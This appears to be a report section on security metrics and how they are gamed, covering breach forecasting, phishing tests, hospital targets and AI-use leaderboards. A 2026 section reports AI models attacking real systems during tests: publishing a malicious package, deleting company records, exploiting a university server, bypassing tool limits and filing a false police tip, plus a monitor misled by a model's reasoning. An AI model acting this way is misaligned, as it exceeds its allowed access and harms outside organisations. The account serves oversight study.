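| 40 | 7% | 14% |

Even with perfect detection, it would take 59 clean quarters, or nearly 15 years, to bring the limit below 5 per cent.

Anthropic's 2026 record is an example of imperfect detection. At the end of June, a chart of known cases in which its models had broken into real organisations during tests would have shown zero for both quarters. In July the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as severe.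 The count for the first half of the year rose from zero only because the company searched more thoroughly.

### Forecasting breaches from outside

If breaches are too rare to learn from, a company could track more frequent events that tend to come before a breach. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tested whether outsiders could do this without the organisations' help.

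The researchers collected 258 measurements of each organisation's network. Some were signs of neglect, such as mail servers that would relay anyone's messages or websites with certificates that browsers did not trust. Others came from public blacklists of internet addresses that had sent spam, hosted phishing pages or scanned other networks for weaknesses. They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, on more than 1,000 incidents reported between mid-2013 and the end of 2014. At one setting, it flagged 90 per cent of the organisations that had an incident and 10 per cent of those that had none.

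These rates sound better than they are when breaches are uncommon. If 200 of 10,000 companies will have a breach next year, the program would flag 180 of them, along with 980 companies that won't. Only about 16 per cent of the flagged companies would have a breach, compared with 0.2 per cent of the rest. An insurer with thousands of customers could make good use of that difference. But for the board of a single flagged company, the chance of avoiding a breach that year would still be about five in six.

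The forecast also covers the wrong kind of breach for an AI developer. In the largest of the three incident collections, 368 of the 656 categorised incidents were attacks on web applications and only 16 were espionage. Liu and colleagues left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders because they kept only incidents that directly reflected cyber-security problems. They also believed organisations vastly under-report incidents, so some of the supposedly safe organisations had probably been breached.

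Commercial security ratings, which insurers and large customers buy, rely on the same kind of outside measurement. A good rating is some evidence that a company looks after its public-facing computers. But it can't reflect how many employees can copy a model's weights, because nobody can measure that from the internet.

Scores for tools that detect attacks inside a network have a different weakness. Le compared studies that rank detection algorithms and found that they disagree. One ranked a random forest first with 99.9 per cent accuracy, ahead of two types of neural network at 98 per cent, while two others each ranked a different neural network first. Le attributes this to differences in how the studies ran their tests, which were more than enough to account for the gaps between the algorithms. Accuracy is also a poor measure when attacks are rare. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a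 detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99 per cent accurate.

### What a phishing test measures

Many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails and report the share of people who click on the link. This click rate is easy to produce every month, but it depends heavily on what the email says, so a fall doesn't necessarily show progress.

The best evidence comes from UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system that sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees in 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the eight monthly rounds, which used ten different messages, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*.

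| Subject of the fake email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 7.6% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

A security team that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June could report that clicks had fallen by 94 per cent. Sending them in the opposite order would make the same staff appear 17 times more likely to click.

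The hospital system also tested whether training reduces clicks. It randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950 people. Members of the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, they saw a training page, either plain text or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for. Averaged over the ten messages, 13.8 per cent of the control group clicked, against 12.0 per cent of the trained groups. The difference of 1.7 points (before rounding) was statistically significant, but it is one-seventeenth of the gap in click rates between the easiest and hardest emails.

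The effect was so small partly because people barely looked at the training. More than half of visits to the page ended within ten seconds, and less than 24 per cent of users completed the training. Those who finished the interactive version were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, though people who finish training may already be more careful.

Completion of the hospital's annual security course was a coverage metric with no visible connection to the outcome. On average, 83.7 per cent of employees were up to date with the course when a fake email arrived, but those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The comparison was not randomised, because employees took the course on the anniversary of their last one. Even so, a company that raised its completion rate from 84 to 100 per cent would have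 little reason to expect fewer clicks.

An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found that voluntary training after a click did not help people recognise later emails, and that 801 people in the trained group clicked at least twice, against 647 in the untrained group. By contrast, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that a programme for more than 1,300 employees cut their susceptibility by 52 per cent within six to eight months. That is a change over time, so it could partly reflect easier emails or staff turnover. New employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of successful phishing attempts, so a pause in hiring could lower the rate even if nobody had learned anything. The paper says that random allocation and statistical modelling reduced such problems but did not remove them.

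*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* also compares its final rate with an industry benchmark of 4.1 per cent. At UC San Diego Health, the same workforce would have beaten that benchmark with only two of the ten emails.

A low click rate doesn't protect a company, since an attacker may need only one click. At 1.8 per cent, the lowest rate in the study, someone who sent 200 emails would have a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one click. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of the hospital's employees clicked at least once, up from about 10 per cent in the first month. So the click rate matters less than what an attacker can do with a stolen password and how soon somebody reports the email. A company that still wants to track clicks should send the same message to comparable groups and keep one group untrained.

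### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured about 180. The site had recorded a very low injury rate the year before. This rate counts injuries that need more than first aid. Most of them are falls, cuts and strains, so a company can lower the rate with better gloves and handrails without reducing the risk of an explosion.

Explosions have different causes. That morning, operators restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower. The gauge showed the liquid below 10 feet and falling while it actually rose to about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not go off. The liquid escaped through a vent and caught fire, and the people who died were contractors working in and around nearby trailers.

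The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the accident, concluded that BP had relied on the injury rate as a sign of safety although it did not reflect the risk of a major accident. That risk came from worn-out instruments, postponed maintenance and poor start-up practices, which do not show up in an injury rate until something goes badly wrong. The injury figures were not fraudulent and measured a worthwhile kind of safety, but managers also took them as evidence of how likely a major accident was.

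An AI developer could make the same mistake. Phishing click rates and counts of patched laptops resemble the injury rate, because they cover small, frequent problems that staff can steadily reduce. The theft of a model's weights would be more like the explosion. Relying on a single reassuring number is even riskier in security than at a refinery, because attackers look for the weakest point.

After the Texas City refinery explosion, the American Petroleum Institute introduced a set of indicators for this kind of accident. They range from large leaks, through smaller leaks and near misses, to faults in maintenance and training. The smaller events are common enough to count, and they involve the same equipment as the disasters. Someone choosing security indicators could likewise ask whether an event is a small version of the incident the company fears.

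### AI agents on real systems in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It would have scored very well on any scorecard of this work.

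The incidents happened in an area the work had not covered. "What this work missed was evaluations", the company wrote, especially those run by third parties. In cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the fault to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

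Four models went on to attack real systems in a total of seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

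Anthropic says its internal security was not a contributing factor, because the models did not have to break out of anything. That is fair if security means protecting the company's own weights and systems. But the victims were other organisations, and a company that measures only the security of its own assets will still score well when its models damage other organisations' assets.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, including some on government websites. Most were what the company calls persistence, where Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that when a university's analysis tool failed, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and ran its calculations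 there. It also reports that several models used free link-shortening services to get round a length limit that Anthropic puts on some of its web tools, partly to block injection attacks. A coverage metric could have shown that limit in place on every tool that was supposed to have it, even while models were getting round it.

The case that got the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Late on 18 July, it used the form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder to send in a false tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things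 or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. A count of broken rules could therefore have stayed at zero.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip either, because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. The tip therefore did little harm, and it would have appeared in the site's statistics as a blocked message.

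Anthropic has not published a dashboard for this period. The table shows how common indicators would probably have looked at the end of June 2026, based on the company's later accounts.

| Indicator | Likely reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that can read model weights | Green | The number was falling, and no model took any weights |
| Teams that had met the hardening criteria | Green | Most had, but the criteria missed outside test environments |
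| Overdue software flaws | Green or unaffected | The models used an open connection in a partner's setup |
| Attack success rate | Unaffected | Nobody was attacking the models |
| Known incidents of this kind | Green | The search for them began in late July |
| Pre-release tests of model behaviour | Green | They gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe |
| Share of evaluation runs with live monitoring | Red | The company generally checked only a sample, afterwards |
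| Outside test environments checked for internet access before each run | Red | The open connection went unnoticed |
| Outgoing connections from supposedly offline tests | Red | The models were using the internet for hours |

The last three indicators would have been far more useful than the others, and none is hard to calculate. But someone first had to recognise that a test environment needed protecting, or that others needed protection from it. Companies usually build their indicators around assets and attackers they have already thought of.

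That applies to tests of model behaviour too. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave the model mixed signals about whether it was in a simulation. It has since built one, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. Anthropic cautions that these tests are simulations and may not predict what a model does on real systems.

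Anthropic now expects outside testers to verify that an environment is sealed before each evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. In October it also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In the company's tests, its new detection measures blocked every case in the October report.

That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases when it ran the test. By the same arithmetic as for clean quarters, a monitor that caught all four known incidents could still miss up to 53 per cent of similar ones, at 95 per cent confidence. Another of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, missed one of the known incidents. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitor, itself an AI model, treated this as true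 and judged that nobody was being harmed.

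## How are security metrics gamed, and how can it be caught?

Gaming a metric means improving the number without improving what it stands for, or while making that worse. A team with overdue flaws can reclassify them as minor, get permission to leave them open, or remove the affected server from the list of systems the metric covers. Any of these can also be the right decision, so a dashboard alone is rarely enough to prove that anyone cheated. The best-measured cases come from public services, which governments judged by numbers long before companies scored their software teams.

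### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law is that any regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The British economist Charles Goodhart first stated it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, reprinted in a book as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The paper describes the British authorities' experience with a new approach to managing money, adopted in 1971, as troublesome. The better-known version of the law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

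*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in English health care, explains that metrics are gamed because people change what they do when they know that someone will use their data to control them. Suppose a company finds that teams with few overdue flaws suffer fewer break-ins. If it then grades teams on overdue flaws, some will reduce the number in ways that don't prevent break-ins, and the number will predict break-ins less well.

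Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion, arguably before Goodhart did. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Campbell's law, which says that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, police departments were under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, and a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some that other people had committed.

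How much harm gaming does depends on the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the form depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal. Very large gaps, even if rare, favour the harmful form. A count of overdue flaws may well have such gaps, because most flaws do no harm but a few could let attackers steal a company's model weights.

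### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways in which a measure can diverge from the goal it represents, only one of which involves people with conflicting aims.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If a score equals true quality plus random error, the highest scorers tend to be lucky as well as good. Suppose a company chooses a supplier by security rating. Suppliers' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 70 points and a standard deviation of 10, and the rating adds random error that follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation. A supplier rated 90 then has an expected quality of 70 + (90 − 70) × 10² ÷ (10² + 10²) = 80. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, says it seems the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies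 the correction. The company can learn to expect 80, but it still can't tell which of its suppliers were lucky.

Extremal failure occurs when a measure works in the ordinary range but stops working at the extremes. A company that cuts its average patching time from 60 days to 14 is probably safer. If it then pushes for a few hours for every patch, engineers may skip their tests, and after a couple of outages they may turn off automatic updates. *Embedded Agency* notes that such failures are harder to anticipate than noise because the change can come suddenly.

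Causal failure happens when managers change a number without changing what it used to reflect. A company might notice that teams that finish their security training have fewer flaws in their code. If conscientious managers cause both, ordering everyone to finish the training will raise the completion rate without making any manager more conscientious. Managers can also cause this failure by accident. The number of alerts depends on the scanner as well as the code, so making the scanner less sensitive to reduce false alarms also hides some real flaws.

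Adversarial failure involves someone with different aims, such as an attacker or an employee. An attacker who learns that companies repair critical flaws first may look for a way in through two or three medium ones. A company that pays engineers for each flaw they fix gives them a reason to write flaws. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a similar story, possibly a legend, in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them.

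All four get worse as more effort goes into improving the number, so Manheim and Garrabrant regard AI as an especially important case. An AI agent told to bring the number of security warnings to zero may find that the quickest way is to delete the check.

### From 70 to 93 per cent without a repair

Suppose a company found 100 critical flaws last quarter. Its teams fixed 70 by the deadline, and the other 30 are overdue. Before the board meeting, the teams relabel 15 of the overdue flaws as "high" instead of "critical" and get exemptions for another 10.

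| Step | Critical flaws counted | Fixed on time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| After relabelling 15 | 85 | 70 | 82% |
| After exempting 10 more | 75 | 70 | 93% |

No one fixed any flaws between the first row and the last. The teams would have had to fix 23 more by the deadline to reach 93 per cent honestly.

Relabelling critical flaws as high-severity can improve the on-time rate for high-severity flaws too. Suppose the company also had 200 high-severity flaws and fixed 160 of them on time, or 80 per cent. High-severity flaws have a longer deadline, and if the teams fix the 15 relabelled flaws within it, the figure rises to 175 out of 215, or 81 per cent. The company can then report progress in both categories, although it fixed those 15 flaws after their original deadline.

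Some relabelling of severity is necessary. Kalfus and Lisko explain that some flaws other companies call critical had little or no effect on DigitalOcean's platform, while some with lower ratings mattered a great deal. An honest review should raise some ratings as well as lower others, and it shouldn't depend on whether the deadline has passed.

The other common ways of gaming metrics are just as hard to tell from good management. A team may exclude a neglected server from the count by calling it a test machine, which may be true. A team may also improve its mean time to remediate by closing easy flaws first, as in the earlier example of nine minor flaws and one severe one, and may believe this is what the dashboard is meant to encourage.

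The easy way to get a good security score for an AI model is to test it against known attacks. Campbell described an experiment in Texarkana schools that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions that would be on the final test. A developer that trains a model on a published list of jailbreaks and then reports how well it resists the same list is doing something similar. The developer may not intend to deceive anyone, since training on known attacks is sensible, but it is a mistake to reuse those attacks in the test.

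The simplest way to game a security metric is to not report incidents, and this also leaves the least evidence. Police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved could delay recording a complaint until they had solved the crime, and nobody else had a record to check. A security team can do the same by calling a break-in an "anomaly" until the investigation ends. A company that rewards low incident counts therefore discourages its staff from looking for incidents and from reporting them honestly.

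### How exceptions emptied a figure at Segment

Segment, the customer-data company whose debt formula DigitalOcean adopted, built its first security dashboard from task-tracker records. It showed how many flaws were open, what kinds they were and how many had missed their deadlines. According to ramimac, the company then noticed that risk acceptance was making the figure for missed deadlines less meaningful.

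Once someone accepts the risk of a flaw, it no longer has a deadline and stops counting as overdue. If a company has 40 overdue flaws and accepts the risk of 30, the dashboard shows 10. The number can fall every month without any change to the software. Ellett, who built the programme, called the result a "junk drawer of exceptions", some of them permanent.

Segment replaced risk acceptance, a permanent exception that needs one signature, with an extension of the due date, so the flaw would come back for another decision. It also introduced a measure of security debt, which let it compare teams and add up the results for the whole organisation. It reviewed the largest debts at a monthly meeting. The public accounts don't cover how much the debt fell or whether the company had fewer incidents.

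The debt formula can be gamed in the same ways. The severe flaw in the earlier example was 60 days late and had a debt of 600. Relabelling it as minor would cut the debt to zero, because teams have longer to fix minor flaws. A 60-day extension would do the same if the formula used the new deadline. To prevent this, a company could calculate debt from the original severity and deadline, and show the figure with approved changes next to it.

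Other organisations have reported similar trouble with exceptions. Kalfus and Lisko write that flaws often end up in a company's risk register after missing a deadline, and that companies often accept this if an executive signs the entry once a year. DigitalOcean never used that method. In August, EDUCAUSE's *Hotline* (2026), an advice column for university security staff, printed a letter about department heads who signed risk acceptance forms because a control was inconvenient. Some didn't want to use a second login step, and others didn't want to patch an old system on schedule. The letter describes only one workplace, but cost didn't justify the exceptions there, because the writer already had the money for the controls.

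### Waiting times in English hospitals

The English health service offers much better evidence of gaming, because outsiders checked some of its figures. From 2001 the government gave each health care organisation an annual star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, with a few key ones counting most. It published the ratings, and managers of poorly rated organisations risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror".

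Reported performance improved sharply. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3 per cent did, even though more people were using the departments. In March 2003, almost no patients in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In the countries without star ratings, the share of patients on waiting lists who had waited that long was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

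In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients in an official survey said they had. Patients may misjudge time, and some hospitals' recording systems were more than ten years old, so the 19-point gap isn't all gaming. The survey figure had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, which suggests that waits did get shorter, but the official figure rose by more than twice as much over roughly the same period.

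Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Without interference, the number of calls reached in each successive minute should decline fairly smoothly. Some services' charts had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it, which strongly implies that staff had changed times between eight and nine minutes. Inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance services. Services also defined life-threatening calls differently, so these made up fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls in some areas and more than 50 per cent in others.

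Hospitals found several ways to meet the four-hour target. Doctors reported that managers brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was taking its measurements. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which could leave no ambulance free for the next emergency. Another target required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, and one response was to put trolleys in hallways and call them beds.

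The most serious harm occurred in work the targets didn't cover. A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards the target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and this is probably an underestimate. A software company could make a similar mistake if it met its deadlines for new flaws by taking engineers away from checking that old repairs still worked.

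Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 hospital organisations and found reporting errors in 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting in three. Fraud at that rate could hardly explain the whole difference between England and its neighbours, though less blatant gaming may explain some of it. The star ratings were also unrelated to the quality of adult critical care. The evidence suggests that the targets shortened waits and that the published figures exaggerated the gain.

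### Rankings of AI use in 2026

In 2026, several technology companies counted how many tokens each employee's AI tools processed. As had happened with waiting times, staff at Meta, Amazon and Microsoft reacted much as Goodhart's law would predict. Token counts measure activity rather than security, but all three companies build or run AI systems.

At Meta, a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" listed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Fortune (2026) reported in April that it was taken down two days after the press found out about it. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reports that some Amazon employees told reporters their colleagues were using an internal tool called MeshClaw to automate unnecessary work and raise their token counts. Amazon later closed its leaderboard, saying it had achieved its goal of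 encouraging people to use AI. Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Some admitted cheating themselves, one after managers had said they weren't using AI enough.

A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that they didn't care about a leaderboard but feared looking like someone who used too little AI. So they asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, although this was about ten times slower than reading the answers there, and had the AI build prototypes of features that nobody planned to make.

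Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Fortune (2026), which quoted him in July, also linked the trend of using AI for its own sake to Uber, which had spent its AI budget for the year in four months. It is unclear how much of Uber's spending was waste, since useful work also consumes tokens.

These accounts come from a few mostly anonymous employees, so they show that people gamed the counts but not how many did. They still give reason to be wary of measuring AI security work by volume. A company could easily count the tokens its agents use looking for flaws, or the attacks its automated red team attempts, but both counts would take very little effort to inflate.

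### Cheating and honest misdirected effort

Bevan and Hood sort people who work under targets into four types. "Saints" report their own failures. "Honest triers" share the organisation's goals and neither manipulate the data nor volunteer bad news. "Reactive gamers" also share the goals, but game the numbers when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" don't share the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing.

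An engineer who closes nine minor flaws because the dashboard rewards it is probably an honest trier. The engineer has done real work in the wrong order, and a better metric would fix that. A manager who relabels a flaw the day before the deadline without looking at it is a reactive gamer. An employee who falsely marks a server as patched to keep a way in for a thief is closest to a rational maniac. A better metric would not help in that case, because the employee would adapt to it.

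Motives are often mixed, so whether people act openly is a better guide to gaming. A team that asks for an exemption, explains why and leaves the record intact has made a decision that others can review. If it changes the date it found a flaw, it has falsified a record, even if the flaw turns out to be harmless. The English auditors had to make this distinction too, after nine hospital organisations improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases, junior staff had followed established procedures that were wrong, while other cases looked like deliberate manipulation.

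People can also move from one type to another. Bevan and Hood fear that honest staff who watch others succeed by gaming will learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. A company that treats all gaming as fraud could speed up this shift by making everyone hide ordinary mistakes, but ignoring gaming also speeds it up.

### Four tests of a suspicious number

An analyst can look for bunching just before a deadline. Suppose teams used to close about four flaws a day at every age. After the company sets a 30-day deadline, they close 36 flaws aged 28 to 30 days and only two aged 31 to 33 days. The old rate would give 12 in each group. Some of this bunching is intended, because a deadline is meant to make people work faster, so the analyst has to test the software to see whether the flaws are gone. If 3 per cent of flaws closed earlier are still there, but 25 per cent of those closed in the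 last three days before the deadline are, the teams were probably closing tickets without repairing the code.

Bunching can also mean that good teams have slowed down. Targets give people who do better than required a reason to drift back towards the limit, so flaws that once took five days to fix may start to take 28. Teams may also hold back because managers often raise a target as soon as people reach it. In the Soviet Union, a sensible factory director reportedly exceeded the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25, for fear of being set a much higher target the next year. DigitalOcean raised its target only weeks after setting it. Nothing suggests that its teams held back, but a company that repeatedly raises targets this quickly gives its teams a reason to.

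Sudden changes in severity are easy to find if the system keeps the original rating. Suppose teams normally lower the severity of 5 per cent of critical flaws. After managers start to discuss the figure in performance reviews, teams lower 15 per cent, mostly in the last week before the deadline, and hardly ever raise one. The timing and direction of these changes are more suspicious than the total. A new scanner that exaggerates severity could also lead to many corrections, but those would come soon after each finding.

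An analyst can catch a shrinking denominator by reconciling the counts, as an accountant does with stock. The flaws open at the start, plus new ones, minus repaired ones, should equal the flaws open at the end. In the worked example, the company found 100 critical flaws and repaired 70, so 30 should remain. The dashboard shows five, so 25 left the count without a repair. The analyst can then ask who approved each of those removals. The same check works on lists of servers, where machines should disappear only when someone has switched them off.

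Red-team results that disagree with the dashboard deserve the most attention, but a successful attack doesn't always mean the dashboard is wrong. If 93 per cent of machines have a control, a red team that looks for the weakest machine should often find one without it. Testers can check the figure with a random sample. If they pick 30 machines at random and find the control on only 21, the dashboard is almost certainly wrong, because a sample that bad would occur about once in 7,000 times if the true share were 93 per cent. In England, the patient survey served as an independent check because hospitals couldn't edit the answers.

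A fourfold check like this can raise suspicion of gaming but can't prove it. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between indicators that work like dials, which give a reading, and those that work like tin openers, which only show that someone should look inside. Most signs of gaming are of the second kind.

### Remedies and what they cost

A company can pair each metric with another that gets worse if people game the first. For example, it could report the share of flaws fixed on time next to the number of exemptions and the share of closed flaws that testers find again. Anthropic similarly publishes how often its models refuse harmful requests alongside how often they help with allowed ones. Pairs are easy to calculate, but they take up readers' attention, and teams can shift the damage to something neither metric measures. The English star ratings had about 50 kinds of targets, and none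 covered the missed eye appointments. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, which Bevan and Hood cite, also implies that adding more poor measures won't remove the distortion.

Independent sampling addresses gaming more directly. Bevan and Hood recommend auditing the data itself and making the checks unpredictable, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is on. If a reviewer outside the team rechecked a random one in ten relabelled or exempted flaws, the sample would have a better than nine in ten chance of including at least one of 25 improper removals, but it would usually miss a single one. For a company that makes 200 such decisions a quarter, the checks would take 20 hours at an hour each. Finding reviewers who know the systems and don't report to the manager whose numbers they are checking is harder.

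Unpredictable checks may make staff feel that the rules are secret. Bevan and Hood propose that the company publish how it chooses its samples, and later the results, and withhold only which items it will check next.

Blame-free reporting removes a reason to hide incidents. St George's, a London hospital organisation, twice drew attention to bad runs in its own heart and lung transplant programme and chose to suspend the work. A company gets such warnings only if the people who give them don't suffer for it. Voluntary reports can still miss a lot. Of the nine English organisations with altered waiting lists, four found the problem themselves, but the other five came to light only under pressure from outsiders, so voluntary reports would have missed more than half. A company that promises not to blame people who report incidents also gives up some ability to punish carelessness, and it has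 to exclude falsified records from that promise or it will protect cheats.

A company can enforce a yes-or-no requirement instead of scoring it. ramimac advises security teams to turn measurements into invariants, which are conditions the system never lets anyone break. If a model's storage refuses every request that lacks a second person's approval, there is no approval rate to inflate. Engineers lose some flexibility, and the company should then track the number of emergency bypasses. Enforcement does little for matters of judgement, such as whether a design is sound or how severe a flaw is.

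A reduction in security debt can also be cosmetic. McCarthy's slides, *Scale Security Programs with Scorecarding* (2025), list "locally-visible debt reductions" as one way that efforts to pay off debt fail. For example, a team's chart may look better because the team moved a badly maintained service to another team. Counting debt across the whole company would catch this. McCarthy also argues that the best amount of security debt is more than zero, since some repairs cost more than they are worth. A team that reports no debt for a year may be excellent, but it is worth adding to the random sample.

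Companies can also retire a metric, as Meta and Amazon did with their AI leaderboards. This makes sense when gaming the count costs money and the count measures little that is useful. It is riskier with a measure that has done some good. Patients in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings to distort their care, but they waited longer than patients in England. A cautious company could stop grading teams on a figure but keep collecting it, since people would then have less reason to manipulate it. It would still need to collect the figure properly. England's planned replacement for star ratings relied more on self-assessment and readily available data than on site visits, which Bevan and Hood expected to make gaming harder to find.
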